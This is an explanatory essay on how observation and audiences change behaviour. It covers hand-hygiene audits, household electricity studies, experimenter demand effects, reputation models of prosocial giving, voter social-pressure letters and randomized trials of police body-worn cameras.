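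In a trial with 10,597 patients in France, Berkhout and colleagues put up posters and laid out pamphlets about flu vaccination in some doctors' waiting rooms but not in others. Vaccination rose by about 3 percent in both groups while it fell by 2.4 percent in the district as a whole. The researchers eventually decided that the doctors who consented to the trial were probably the ones who already believed in vaccinating their patients. It seemed less likely that being studied had led them to vaccinate more, because they had done nothing except consent, and the researchers took the vaccination figures from insurance claims.

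Alcohol research has a similar puzzle, because heavy drinkers in comparison groups often cut down a good deal. Heather (2014), in *Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions*, discusses an English trial with 756 patients in which counseling did no better than a leaflet. A magazine for doctors concluded that a leaflet was enough. Heather objects that improvement in the leaflet group doesn't show that the leaflet worked, because drinkers may also cut down when a bad spell passes, when drinking is declining generally, or when researchers question them.

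People may still react more strongly to observation than the low figures from the better studies indicate. Six of the eight randomized trials in the review by McCambridge and colleagues tested the effect of answering questions, while all six observational studies concerned doctors and other health workers whose work researchers were watching or checking. The gap in results between the two kinds of study may therefore come partly from bias in the observational studies and partly from a real difference between the effects of answering questions and of being watched at work.

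### Hand cleaning in sight of an auditor

Hospitals are a good place to study the stronger kind of observation because they routinely send auditors onto the wards to watch whether staff clean their hands. For *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (2014), Srigley, Furness and colleagues used a location system in two units of a Canadian hospital. The system recorded every use of soap and alcohol rub for eight months and tracked where the auditors were. According to EHS Today, a workplace safety magazine, the study covered 12 audits. The auditors wore white coats and came unannounced, and the staff knew that researchers would use the data but not what for.

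Srigley and colleagues found that hand-cleaning dispensers in a hospital hallway were used 3.75 times an hour when they were within an auditor's sight. Dispensers out of sight at the same time were used 1.48 times an hour, so a busy time of day cannot explain the difference. The dispensers' position cannot explain it, because the same dispensers were used 1.07 times an hour a week earlier. The rate was 1.50 in the few minutes before the auditors arrived, so it is unlikely that they came when the hallway was already busy. Use inside patients' rooms did not change significantly. Staff who could see an auditor evidently cleaned their hands more where the auditor could see them.

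*Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* describes this result as a threefold increase in compliance, but the system counted only how often people used a dispenser, not how often they should have. If staff had already been cleaning their hands on 40 percent of the occasions that required it, compliance could not have tripled, because that would be 120 percent. Some of the extra cleaning may have been for show, by people who had no need to clean their hands at that moment.

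Results from other hospitals vary widely. Purssell, Drey and colleagues (2020), in *The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care*, reviewed nine studies that compared routine open audits with simultaneous counts by a hidden observer, an electronic counter or a camera. The estimated effect of open auditing ranged from −6.9 percent, a slight reversal, to 65.3 percent. It was only 4.2 percent in one intensive care study and 16.4 percent in transplant units, and it was largest where researchers collected data across a whole hospital or a group of general hospitals. Purssell and colleagues suggest that staff who look after very sick patients already clean their hands more, which leaves less room for improvement. They also suspect that managers steered researchers toward wards with good habits. Part of the variation must be measurement error, because none of the nine studies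 fully explained how the hidden or electronic counts were checked, and in one the covert observers had only a day of training and a day of supervised practice.

The gap between open and covert counts of hand cleaning may have grown over time. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* puts it at 7 to 16 percentage points in studies from before 2009 and 30 to 34 points in later ones. In 2009 hospitals adopted the World Health Organization's "Five Moments", a list of the occasions on which staff should clean their hands, as the standard for audits. Staff can learn from the published list exactly what an auditor is looking for, so the gap should widen if people act on what they guess an observer wants. But each range is based on only a handful of studies, and they come from different hospitals.

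Some of the larger estimates of how observation affects behavior mistakenly compare an observed hour with the whole day. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports that, in the second phase of a study in a São Paulo intensive care unit, human observers recorded 64.7 percent compliance and an electronic system recorded 70.6 percent over the same sessions. With no observer present, the system recorded 40.3 percent. The paper attributes the drop of 25 to 30 points to the Hawthorne effect, but the lower figure comes from monitoring around the clock.

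*Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026) compared hand cleaning during the same hours with and without an observer. In a German intensive care unit, a student openly watched two rooms on ten weekday mornings while Wi-Fi dispensers counted their uses. Between seven and eight o'clock, staff in those rooms cleaned their hands 2.56 times per patient, compared with 1.37 times in the same rooms on mornings without the student. In neighboring rooms on the observation days, the figure was 1.55, slightly higher than on ordinary days. A little of the effect may have spread next door, but the study is too small to be sure.

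The student recorded compliance of 70 percent. Rahe and colleagues estimate that it was about 53 percent without an observer, because they reduce the 70 by 24 percent, the difference they give between days with and without observation. But the rates they print for the full session are 3.9 cleanings per patient per hour with observation and 2.6 without, a difference of one third, which would lower the estimate to 47 percent. Both calculations assume that patients needed care equally often on both sets of days.

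The German dispensers also measured how much rub people took. The amount per cleaning was almost the same on both sets of days, 2.9 milliliters and 2.8. Staff cleaned their hands more often when the student was counting cleanings, but they didn't take more rub each time, which the student wasn't measuring. There was little room for improvement, since the recommended amount is 3 milliliters. Rahe and colleagues report that a well-known hygiene specialist on the same unit regularly recorded 80 to 85 percent, and they think the observer's authority makes a difference. However, the specialist's counts come from other years, and two observers can also count differently.

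None of these studies shows why staff clean their hands more in front of an auditor. They may want to do what the auditor hopes for or avoid a bad report, or the clipboard may remind them. The dispenser data do show that an observer whose purpose everyone knows can change a quick, easy action by far more than the pooled averages suggest.

### Telling households that they are in a study

An electricity meter runs whether or not anybody is studying the household, so researchers can measure what people use when they are not thinking about an observer. For *The Hawthorne Effect and Energy Awareness* (2013), Schwartz, Fischhoff, Krishnamurti and Sowell sent postcards to randomly chosen customers of an American utility, telling them they were in a one-month study of household electricity use. The researchers gave them no advice, feedback or payment for using less. The households that got postcards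 used 2.7 percent less electricity during the study than households that had heard nothing, and the difference disappeared when the study ended. For a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, that is just under one kilowatt-hour a day.

This is close to a pure measure of reactivity, because the groups differed only in what people knew. The effect is small compared with the hospital results, but no observer was present in the home, and saving electricity takes more sustained effort than pressing a dispenser.

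Answers to a follow-up survey suggested that the postcards had made people more aware of their energy use, which fits the attention account. But almost anyone who hears of a study of household electricity will guess that the researchers want people to use less. To separate the effect of attention from the effect of that guess, Schwartz and colleagues would have needed another group that was reminded to think about electricity but not told about a study.

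### Stating the wish openly

Researchers can't remove every clue to what they hope for, since people will make guesses about even the blandest instructions. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), the economists Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth propose pushing the guesses as far as they will go in both directions. Take a game in which a player divides $10 between himself and a stranger. In simplified form, their model of his choice is:

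gift = g + φ × b

Here g is what the player would give if he weren't trying to please the researcher. His belief about what she wants is b, which ranges from −1, if he is sure she wants small gifts, to 1, if he is sure she wants large ones. The weight φ measures how far he will go to please her. In an ordinary experiment nobody knows b, so nobody can work out g from the gift. But the researcher can tell one randomly chosen group that she hopes for larger gifts, which moves b close to 1, and tell another that she hopes for smaller ones, which moves it close to −1. The average g should then lie between the two groups' average gifts. For example, if players give an average of $3.30 when she asks for more and $2.80 when she asks for less (invented figures), the average g should be between those amounts.

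De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth measured demand effects, which are changes in people's behavior caused by their beliefs about what researchers want. They used 11 standard tasks, including sharing money, taking risks and doing tedious work, with about 19,000 participants, most of them online. In the milder version, they told participants that they expected people given these instructions to do more, or less, than they normally would. The two groups differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's choices spread around the average. If it is $2 in the sharing game, the difference is 26 cents.) In the blunter version, they told participants that doing more, or less, would be a favor to the researchers, and the difference grew to about 0.6 standard deviations, or $1.20 in the same example. Few experimenters reveal their hopes as plainly as even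 the milder wording does, so they conclude that demand effects in ordinary experiments of this kind are probably modest.

The method can also test whether a finding holds in the worst case. Suppose players give more after seeing a photograph of the stranger. They may do so only because they guessed from it that the researcher wanted generosity. To check, the researcher can ask players who see the photograph to give less and players who don't to give more. If those who see it still give more than the others, a wish to please her cannot explain the result.

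This method works only if people move in the direction of the request. If enough of them resented it and did the opposite, the range would no longer contain g. The open request must also influence people at least as much as any clues in the ordinary experiment. That assumption seems safe for a few lines of text on a screen, but less so for a white coat and a panic button, or for a doctor whose patient has known her for years. The range also accounts only for how people respond to what they think the experimenter wants. Players in every group know that they are in an experiment and that somebody will see their choice. If that alone makes them more generous, it raises every group's average, and g as well.

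## How reputation changes choices made before an audience

A player in a sharing game may be generous because he wants other people to think well of him. He doesn't have to guess what the experimenter is studying, since most people admire generosity. Outside research, the audience is usually neighbors, colleagues and relatives, and their opinion of him can affect how they treat him for years.

Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, add this motive to an ordinary economic account of costs and benefits. In slightly changed notation, a person chooses how much to contribute to a good cause, a, so as to make her payoff as large as possible:

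payoff = (v + m × y) × a − C(a) + x × [p × E(v | a, y) − q × E(m | a, y)]

The first part is the payoff she would have if nobody ever found out. Her intrinsic value, v, is what contributing is worth to her for its own sake, y is the material reward for each unit she contributes, and m is how much she cares about money. C(a) is the money, time or trouble that contributing takes. The part in square brackets concerns other people's opinion of her. They cannot see v or m, so they estimate them from what she did and the reward offered. E(v | a, y) and E(m | a, y) are their average estimates of v and m. The weights p and q are how strongly she wants to seem generous and to avoid seeming greedy. Visibility, x, can stand for the chance that others find out what she did, the number who hear of it or how long a record lasts.

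### A gift that depends on visibility

Suppose a food bank asks every household on a street to donate an $8 box of groceries and offers nothing in return. The value people put on giving a box is spread evenly from $0 to $10. A woman who values it at $7 would be a dollar worse off if she gave, so she refuses. The organizer then posts a list of givers, which the neighbors have a 40 percent chance of seeing (x = 0.4). Assume that being thought a dollar more generous is worth a dollar to everyone (p = 1).

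Everyone who values giving at $6 or more will now give. Neighbors who see the list will therefore estimate the givers' average value at $8, halfway between $6 and $10, and the refusers' at $3. By giving, the woman raises their estimate of her by $5, and a 40 percent chance of that is worth $2. Her total is now 7 − 8 + 2 = 1, so she gives, although she cares no more about the food bank than before. (For somebody who values giving at exactly $6, the total is zero, which is why the dividing line falls there.)

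| Visibility (x) | Households that give | Neighbors' estimate of givers | Neighbors' estimate of refusers | Her gain from giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | None, they see nothing | None, they see nothing | −$1 |
| 0.4 | 40% | $8.00 | $3.00 | $1 |
| 1 | 70% | $6.50 | $1.50 | $4 |

The audience term is the $2 she gains at a visibility of 0.4, or the $5 she gains at full visibility. Anyone who attributed her gift to her private values alone would conclude that giving is worth at least $8 to her, which is too high.

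The neighbors' estimate of a household they know nothing about is $5. At a visibility of 0.4, giving raises this estimate by $3 and refusing lowers it by $2. When the list is certain to reach everybody, givers gain only $1.50 because most of the street has given, while refusers lose $3.50. Bénabou and Tirole call the gain honor and the loss stigma. The average estimate across the street stays at $5, so the list shifts esteem between households but doesn't increase the total.

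The balance between honor and stigma helps explain why customs differ from place to place. If nearly everybody is fairly generous and only a few people are mean, refusing to give hurts a person's reputation more as refusals become rarer. Each person who starts giving therefore adds to the pressure on the rest, and two streets with the same kinds of people can settle into opposite habits. Bénabou and Tirole expect this pattern for crime, because a criminal record brings a lot of stigma while a clean one earns little honor. They expect the reverse for heroic acts such as donating an organ.

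Publicity also has diminishing returns. People differ in how much they care about their image, so the more visible a good deed is, the more observers suspect it was done for show. In one version of the model, once visibility is high, making an act eight times as visible only doubles the average reputational incentive.

### When an audience discourages the act

The model assumes that observers admire the contribution. If they disapprove of it, the audience term becomes negative. Suppose the neighbors despise the food bank, and a donor loses $1 worth of their good opinion by giving. Someone who values giving at $8.50 would then give in private but not in public.

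The men in the wiring room at Hawthorne worked in front of colleagues who held back anyone who worked too fast. *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* (Levitt and List, 2007) describes a similar case on a British fruit farm, which Bandiera, Rasul and Barankay studied in 2005. Pay there depended on how a worker's output compared with that of the others, so a fast picker reduced everyone else's earnings. Workers held back when their colleagues could see how much they were picking, but not when their colleagues couldn't. If they had simply cared about one another's pay, they would have held back in both cases.

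A material reward for a good deed can also make people less willing to do it in front of others. When blood donors are unpaid, observers can attribute a donation to public spirit. When donors are paid, some may have come for the money, and observers can't tell which. A donation is then weaker evidence of public spirit and stronger evidence of an interest in money. Someone who would have given blood for nothing may stay away because she doesn't want people to think she came for the money.

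When people are rewarded for contributing, the effect of visibility depends on how much they mind seeming greedy. This example uses the version of the model in which people choose how much to contribute, and it assumes that generosity and love of money are unrelated and vary equally across the population. Here x is how visible a person's contribution is, p is how much she wants to seem generous, and q is how much she minds seeming greedy. Without a reward, visibility raises her contribution by x × p. With a reward of one unit for each unit contributed, visibility changes her contribution by x × (p − q) / 2. If she minds seeming greedy twice as much as she wants to seem generous, q is 2p, and visibility lowers her contribution by x × p / 2.

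Bénabou and Tirole find support for the effect of rewards in an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson (2005), who asked 238 people to join a blood-donor program. Among women, 52 percent agreed when offered no payment, 30 percent when offered about $7, and 53 percent when they could donate the money to a cancer charity. The figures for men were 28, 37 and 33 percent. Bénabou and Tirole's model fits these results if women care more than men about appearing compassionate, but that is an assumption. Mellström and Johannesson varied the payment and not the audience, so their results can't show that fewer women would have agreed if their choice had been more visible. Women offered the payment may have declined because they disliked how accepting it would make them look to themselves.

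### Letters about who votes

Switzerland's introduction of voting by mail made voting easier but also made it harder to see who had voted. Bénabou and Tirole cite Patricia Funk's finding that turnout did not rise overall and fell in small communes. This is consistent with some people having voted to be seen, although the reform changed both convenience and visibility.

Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, separated several possible motives for voting in an experiment before Michigan's August 2006 primary election. Eleven days before the vote, they sent one of four letters to each of about 80,000 randomly chosen households and sent nothing to about 100,000 others. All four letters urged people to do their civic duty and vote. The first contained only this appeal, and the second added that researchers were studying the recipients' voting. The third listed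 the past voting of each registered voter in the household, and the fourth also listed the neighbors' past voting. In the third and fourth letters, the researchers promised to send an updated list after the election. They could measure turnout from public voting records instead of asking people.

The gains below come from *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized trials of social policies. Each turnout figure is the gain plus the turnout rate among households that got no letter.

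| Letter | Turnout | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | |
| Civic duty | 31.5% | 1.8 |
| Civic duty and notice of the study | 32.2% | 2.5 |
| Civic duty and the household's record | 34.6% | 4.9 |
| Civic duty and the records of household and neighbors | 37.8% | 8.1 |

Knowing about the study raised turnout by only 0.7 percentage points more than the plain appeal did, a small effect like that of the postcards about household electricity use. Adding the neighbors to the list raised turnout by a further 3.2 points. The third letter had already created an audience of sorts, since relatives could read each other's records. The fourth letter also showed people how often their neighbors voted, and some may have wanted to match them even if nobody was watching. The 3.2 points therefore don't measure the fear of disapproval alone, but they are hard to explain without an audience.

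Households that received the letter with the neighbors' records were also more likely to vote that November and in two primaries in 2008, though not in that year's presidential election. The letter cost $1.93 for each additional vote, compared with about $20 for a typical canvassing campaign. Many recipients phoned to ask not to get such letters again. Green and Gerber later advised campaigns against using it and warned that they would get constant phone calls.

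The Michigan experiment took place under favorable conditions, with few races in doubt and little other campaigning to compete with a letter. The sample was also unusual. According to Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016), in *The Generalizability of Social Pressure Effects on Turnout Across High-Salience Electoral Contexts*, the experiment excluded Black and Hispanic voters, single women, people born between 1930 and 1959, and others who looked like Democratic voters.

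Gerber, Huber and colleagues analyzed a much larger trial in the 2014 midterm elections, which covered 1.96 million people in 17 states. A nonpartisan organization sent most of them a report card that compared their voting record with the typical record in their state, and reminded them that it would check again. Turnout rose by 0.7 points, about a seventh of the gain in Michigan from showing households their own record. The effect hardly varied with how likely people were to vote, so it can't have been smaller only because most people who could be persuaded to vote in a major election were going to vote anyway. The analysis also left out households with more than one person in the trial, which probably excluded many homes where a relative would have seen the report card.

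Rogers, Green and colleagues (2017), in *Social Pressure and Voting*, repeated the test with the neighbors' records in Wisconsin's June 2012 vote on whether to remove the governor. About 65 percent of the people who got no letter voted. The letters still raised turnout, especially among people who seldom voted, but by less than in Michigan. The Wisconsin letters also dropped two parts of the Michigan letter: the question of what would happen if recipients' neighbors knew whether they had voted, and the promise of an updated list. Rogers and colleagues acknowledge that these changes may have weakened the effect.

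### Names on a sign-up sheet

Electricity companies try to prevent blackouts by asking customers to let them turn down air conditioners remotely when demand is very high. Each household that agrees puts up with some discomfort, and everybody on the grid benefits. In *Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment*, Yoeli, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) tested whether Californians were more likely to join such a program if their neighbors could see who had joined. They worked with a power company and 15 homeowners' associations, and posted sign-up sheets in shared areas, usually near the mailboxes. Residents wrote their name and unit number on some sheets, and only a code that didn't identify them on others.

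The sign-up rate was 8.8 percent among residents who had to use their names and 3.0 percent among those who used a code. The company had previously offered $25 for joining, which raised participation by an estimated 0.9 percentage points. Yoeli and colleagues calculated that the company would have had to pay $174 to match the effect of names. Their estimate assumes that the response to money grows in proportion to the amount, which is a large extrapolation from a payment that had hardly any effect.

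If residents sign up to protect their reputation, names should matter most to people who will keep meeting the same neighbors. The pattern was as expected:

| Residents | With a code | With a name |
|---|---|---|
| In apartment buildings | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| In row houses and individual homes | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Owners | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| Renters | 4.5% | 5.9% |

The increases among renters and outside apartment buildings were too small to distinguish from chance. The sign-up sheets were also more conspicuous in apartment buildings, and owners differ from renters in many ways, although the pattern held when Yoeli and colleagues allowed for ethnicity, past electricity use and several other differences. A sheet with names makes each signer's choice public, but it also shows other residents when somebody they know and respect has joined, and they may join for that reason.

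A further test is less convincing. Yoeli and colleagues sent another 1,005 residents the same invitation with no mention of the public benefit. They reasoned that neighbors would not disapprove of someone who ignored a program with no apparent benefit to others. Asking for names raised sign-ups less in this group, from 6.1 to 8.6 percent. But the share who signed with their names was almost the same as before. The gap shrank because twice as many people signed anonymously when the invitation left out the public benefit, and the theory does not predict that increase. The difference between the two invitations was also only weakly significant (P = 0.098).

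### Anonymity in the laboratory

In a dictator game, one player, the dictator, decides how much money to share with a stranger, who has to accept whatever he gets. The dictator gains nothing by sharing, so economists long took sharing as a measure of altruism or fairness. Levitt and List report an experiment in which Hoffman, McCabe, Shachat and Smith (1994) hid the dictators' choices even from the experimenter. Under ordinary conditions, 22 of 48 dictators (46 percent) gave away at least $3 out of $10. When their choices were hidden, only 12 of 77 (16 percent) did.

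Data from two later studies cast doubt on this result. Even if it holds, a demand characteristic (a cue about what the experimenter expects) could explain it. Elaborate precautions to hide a choice may suggest to players that the experimenter expects them to do something shameful, and they may act accordingly.

List, Berrens, Bohara and Kerkvliet (2004) asked people whether they would contribute to a public good, and told them to answer "no" if they chose not to contribute or if their mother was born in the first half of the year. A "no" therefore didn't reveal what a person had decided. More people contributed as their choices became less anonymous, whether to the experimenter or to the other participants.

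People who give under full anonymity may still not be acting from altruism alone, since they know what they did even if no one else does. Bénabou and Tirole point out that their equation also fits someone who wants to think well of herself and later judges her character by her actions. They cite an experiment by Dana, Kuang and Weber (2003) that let players avoid finding out how their choices affected others. Many players who would otherwise have been generous preferred not to know and chose selfishly.

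Levitt and List argue that laboratory games exaggerate how much people care about others, mainly because players know that an experimenter is recording and will examine what they do. Their best example is List's 2006 study of sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers supplied better cards to buyers who offered more money, though nothing obliged them to. List then sent buyers to dealers from the same market at a card show, where the dealers did not know about the study. There, paying more hardly affected quality unless the buyer could have the card graded and might come back. Dealers who had refused to take part in the laboratory seemed even less fair at the show. This suggests that the laboratory results reflected who agreed to take part as well as how being observed changed their conduct, but too few dealers had refused to be sure.

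Colin Camerer, an economist who runs such experiments, replied in 2011 that many of them test general theories and were never meant to predict behavior in a particular market. Levitt and List allow for this use. Camerer also argued that no replicated evidence showed results failing to carry over when researchers had closely matched a laboratory task to its counterpart outside the laboratory. In 2009, Armin Falk and James Heckman objected that people are observed outside the laboratory too.

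The card dealers fit that last objection fairly well. They behaved fairly at the show when their standing with customers was at stake, so the customers were an audience too. The disagreement is therefore partly about which audiences to compare. A dictator game can show that people respond to being seen, and experiments that vary anonymity depend on this. But what players give a stranger while an experimenter keeps records is poor evidence of what they would give if nobody could find out.

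### Pictures of eyes

Some psychologists think that a picture of eyes is enough to make people behave better, even though it does not let anyone see what they do. In their view, humans evolved to react to signs of being watched before considering whether anyone is there. In an experiment by Haley and Fessler (2005), which Levitt and List describe, the share of dictators who gave anything rose from 55 to 88 percent when their computer screen showed a pair of eyes.

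In the best-known study, Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006) hung pictures above an honesty box for coffee and tea in a university tea room. People paid more when the pictures showed eyes than when they showed flowers. *Do Images of 'Watching Eyes' Induce Behaviour That Is More Pro-Social* lists later experiments in which images of eyes increased recycling and charitable giving and reduced littering and bicycle theft.

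These results have not held up well for generosity. Two 2017 meta-analyses by Northover and colleagues, which combined the results of many experiments, found no evidence that eyes or similar cues make people more generous. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* reports that such cues did not affect what paid online workers gave to charity, and cites earlier failures to find an effect in other economic games. In *No effect of 'watching eyes'*, Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021) could not reproduce the effect either. They had also set out to test whether naturally less generous people respond more strongly, which might have explained the conflicting results. More recently, *Imagined eye cue increased altruistic behavior toward charity instead of stranger* found that people who imagined eyes gave more to a charity but not to a stranger.

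The evidence is better for antisocial acts such as littering and theft. A meta-analysis by Dear and colleagues (2019) found that people committed fewer of them when images of eyes were present. *Watching eyes do not stop dogs stealing food* describes this reduction as robust and suggests that results may vary because people have to notice the eyes and be somewhere that being watched could have consequences. A campus bicycle rack meets the second condition much better than an anonymous online game does.

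Bénabou and Tirole's distinction between honor and stigma may explain the difference. Giving a stranger nothing in a game isn't very shameful, but someone caught stealing a bicycle can lose a lot of esteem, so even a slight suspicion of being watched could stop a thief. The thief may also think the poster means there is a camera nearby and worry about the police, in which case the motive is fear of punishment, not concern for reputation.

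## What police body-worn cameras change

Many cities counted on fear of punishment to change officers' conduct when they gave their police cameras. A body-worn camera is a small video and sound recorder that an officer clips to his uniform, pointing outward. The cameras spread quickly in the United States after protests over police killings, and the public mostly hoped that they would restrain the police. Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020), in *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, note that officers came to like the cameras because the footage protects them against false complaints.

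The cameras are supposed to work by deterrence. An officer who remembers that his camera is running expects someone to look at the footage and fears what will happen if they dislike what they see, so he doesn't hit the man he is arresting. The same fear could restrain the man, if he notices the camera. Being filmed may also affect an officer more directly, by making him think about how he is behaving, so that he follows the rules even if he expects nobody to watch the footage.

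If fear of punishment does the work, every link matters, because the chances multiply. Suppose an officer records half of his encounters, supervisors view 2 percent of the recordings, and they discipline him for a quarter of the improper blows they see. The chance that a given blow gets him into trouble is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.25, or one in 400. If he had to record everything, it would rise only to one in 200. If supervisors viewed every recording he now makes, it would rise to one in eight. (These figures are invented, and in practice supervisors are much more likely to look up the footage after somebody complains or ends up in the hospital.)

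### Rialto and the ten-trial study

In 2012 and 2013, the criminologist Barak Ariel and his colleagues ran what was probably the first randomized trial of the cameras, in Rialto, California. Over twelve months, they randomly assigned 988 shifts to have officers either wear cameras and record all their contacts with the public or wear none. Officers were about twice as likely to use force on the shifts without cameras.

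The same officers worked shifts with and without cameras, so the result can't be explained by gentler officers getting the cameras. Habits they picked up with a camera may have carried over to shifts without one, in which case the true effect was larger than the measured one. But Ariel and colleagues counted all force, justified or not, so their count can't show whether only unjustified force fell. It also can't show whether force fell because officers restrained themselves, because the people they stopped behaved better, or both.

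Many advocates of cameras cited Rialto, but a larger project did not reproduce its result. In *Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers* (2016), Ariel and colleagues pooled ten trials covering 2.2 million officer-hours in places with just over two million inhabitants. On average, force was about a fiftieth of a standard deviation higher with cameras (d = 0.021; interval −0.089 to 0.130), which is indistinguishable from no effect. People assaulted officers more often when the officers wore cameras, and this effect was small but statistically significant (d = 0.176).

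Ariel and colleagues then grouped the results by how much discretion officers used over when to record. Where officers tended to use their discretion, force was 71 percent higher than on shifts without cameras. Since the average effect across all groups was close to zero, force must have been lower with cameras in some of the other groups. Ariel suggested that an officer who announces mid-argument that he is starting to film may provoke the other person, whereas a warning at the beginning gives both of them a reason to stay calm.

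This explanation is plausible, but the researchers randomized only which shifts had cameras, not how officers used them. When a shift turns violent, officers may have no time to follow the recording rules, in which case the violence would lead them to break the rules rather than result from it.

*Paradoxical Effects of Self-Awareness of Being Observed* (2018) offers an explanation for the increase in assaults on officers. As Lum and colleagues summarize it, officers who are too conscious of the camera may hesitate to take control of a situation and get hurt as a result. Some of the increase may also come from reporting, because an officer who has a shove on video has good grounds to report it as an assault. The increase is also less certain than the ten trials suggest. When Lum and colleagues pooled a wider set of studies, assaults and resistance were 15.9 percent higher with cameras, but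 the interval ran from −4.9 to 41.3 percent.

### Washington and the pooled results

The largest of the early trials covered 2,224 officers in Washington, DC. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) worked with the police department to assign cameras at random to 1,189 of the officers and followed all of them for at least seven months. Per 1,000 officers per year, those with cameras reported 74 more uses of force than those without (standard error 87), drew 57 more complaints (standard error 41) and made 128 fewer arrests for disorderly conduct (standard error 277). None of these differences is twice its standard error, which measures how far chance alone typically moves an estimate. The effects were small and statistically insignificant in each of the city's seven police districts.

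Officers in Washington used their cameras, so a failure to record does not explain why the cameras made no difference to force. Officers with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the rest, and on 98 percent of days in 2016 the department averaged at least one video for every call that an officer with a camera attended. Yokum and colleagues suggest that officers and citizens may not have been thinking about the cameras, because they were busy or had got used to them. They also considered whether bystanders' phones and security cameras had already produced as much restraint as filming can. There are fewer of those at night, but police cameras made no difference to force at night either.

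Most of these trials measure force through officers' own reports, which is a weakness because a camera can change what officers report as well as what they do. If officers use force less often but report a larger share of it, the reported total may stay the same. Yokum and colleagues concede that they could not detect a fall in unreported force, but they think it implausible that a large fall would have left reported force unchanged.

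Lum and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of police body-worn cameras for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social programs. Most of the studies were American, and the search for studies ended in September 2019.

| Outcome | Change with cameras | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints against officers | −16.6% | −30.0 to −0.7 |
| Use of force | −6.8% | −19.5 to 7.9 |
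| Arrests | −3.9% | −12.7 to 5.8 |
| Activity that officers start themselves | +3.8% | −5.2 to 13.5 |
| Calls that dispatchers send officers to | +2.6% | −3.0 to 8.6 |

Only the fall in complaints is statistically significant, and it is hard to interpret. A driver who threatens to complain may change his mind when the police show him the video, or when he remembers it exists. He may drop the complaint out of embarrassment even if it was justified. Complaints would then fall even if officers treated people no better.

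Police leaders had warned that officers with cameras would do only what they had to. Such a fall in police work, including useful work, in response to scrutiny is called de-policing. The figure for activity that officers start themselves, such as traffic stops, shows no sign of it on average, though the studies disagreed widely on most outcomes. Lum and colleagues also found some indication that cameras reduce force more where departments leave officers little choice about recording, but they ask for more research before anyone relies on this finding.

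A newer meta-analysis, *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, American Institutes for Research, October 2025), is inconclusive. It estimates that police reforms reduced force by 11 percent (interval −25 to +5) and complaints by 18 percent (−39 to +12). These estimates cover reforms of every kind, including training and hiring rules, and only 10 of the 18 studies concerned cameras. The results varied so much that a similar reform elsewhere could plausibly cut force by 35 percent or raise it by 22 percent.

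The only clear pattern in that analysis was that force and complaints fell by 31 percent in two randomized trials in which officers or departments chose to take part, whereas compulsory reforms had no significant effect. Jefferys and colleagues take this as a sign that officers' motivation matters. Although randomization makes each trial a fair test among volunteers, those volunteers may differ from officers elsewhere who had no choice. The estimates for voluntary and compulsory reforms also don't differ significantly.

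### When officers share a call

Police officers often work in teams, so officers without cameras spend part of their time beside colleagues who have them. This contamination can hide a real effect. Suppose officers patrol in random pairs and half of all officers wear cameras. An officer without a camera will then have a partner who wears one about half of the time. If any camera at the scene restrains everyone there, comparing officers with and without cameras will show only half of the reduction in incidents.

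In *De-escalation technology* (2022), Barbosa, Fetzer and colleagues argue that this is why so many trials found little effect. They ran an experiment with the Military Police of Santa Catarina, in southern Brazil, who do ordinary patrol work despite their name. For fourteen weeks in 2018, 150 randomly chosen officers wore cameras and 295 others did not. On two random days each week, nobody wore one. The researchers compared about 13,000 dispatches, rather than individual officers, according to whether any officer who attended had been assigned a camera. At least one had in about 58 percent of dispatches. The dispatchers did not know who was wearing a camera.

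Officers were 61.2 percent less likely to use force at dispatches with a camera. They also wrote fuller reports, which mentioned victims 20 percent more often and domestic violence 69 percent more often. On days without cameras, the effect on force disappeared, but the officers who usually wore one kept up their better reporting, which seems to have become something of a habit.

Barbosa and colleagues then analyzed the same experiment in the ways that earlier researchers had used:

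| Comparison | Estimated fall in force |
|---|---|
| Dispatches with and without a camera | 61.2% |
| Officers with and without a camera | 26.5% |
| Days with and without cameras | About 16%, not significant |

The drop from 61.2 to 26.5 percent shows that contamination can conceal more than half of an effect. The comparison of days is weaker evidence because only 58 percent of dispatches had a camera on the days when officers wore them. Even a perfect measurement would therefore have shown a fall of about 36 percent. In Rialto, everyone on a camera shift wore one, so the effect was not diluted in this way.

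Contamination certainly happens. CrimeSolutions' *Body-worn Cameras*, from a U.S. Justice Department database of program evaluations, describes a trial in which complaints fell both for officers with cameras and for colleagues without them in the same districts, compared with officers in districts that had no cameras. How much of the cameras' effect contamination conceals depends on how often officers with and without cameras work together. In *De-escalation technology*, an earlier version of the Santa Catarina paper, Fetzer, Souza and colleagues (2021) expected only a quarter of the effect to survive when half of the officers wear cameras, because three quarters of dispatches would then include a camera. That is too pessimistic, because the loss depends on how often officers *without* cameras work beside someone wearing one, which is half the time if pairs are random.

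A rough calculation suggests that contamination can't explain the result in Washington. Officers with cameras handled a third of the calls by themselves, officers without cameras handled another third, and the two groups shared the rest, so a camera was present at half of the calls that involved an officer without one. If a camera's presence reduced force by 61 percent, officers with cameras should still have used about 44 percent less force than the others. Yokum and colleagues instead found that officers with cameras used slightly more. They also saw no change in force in either group when the cameras arrived, though it should have dropped in both if the cameras had restrained everyone.

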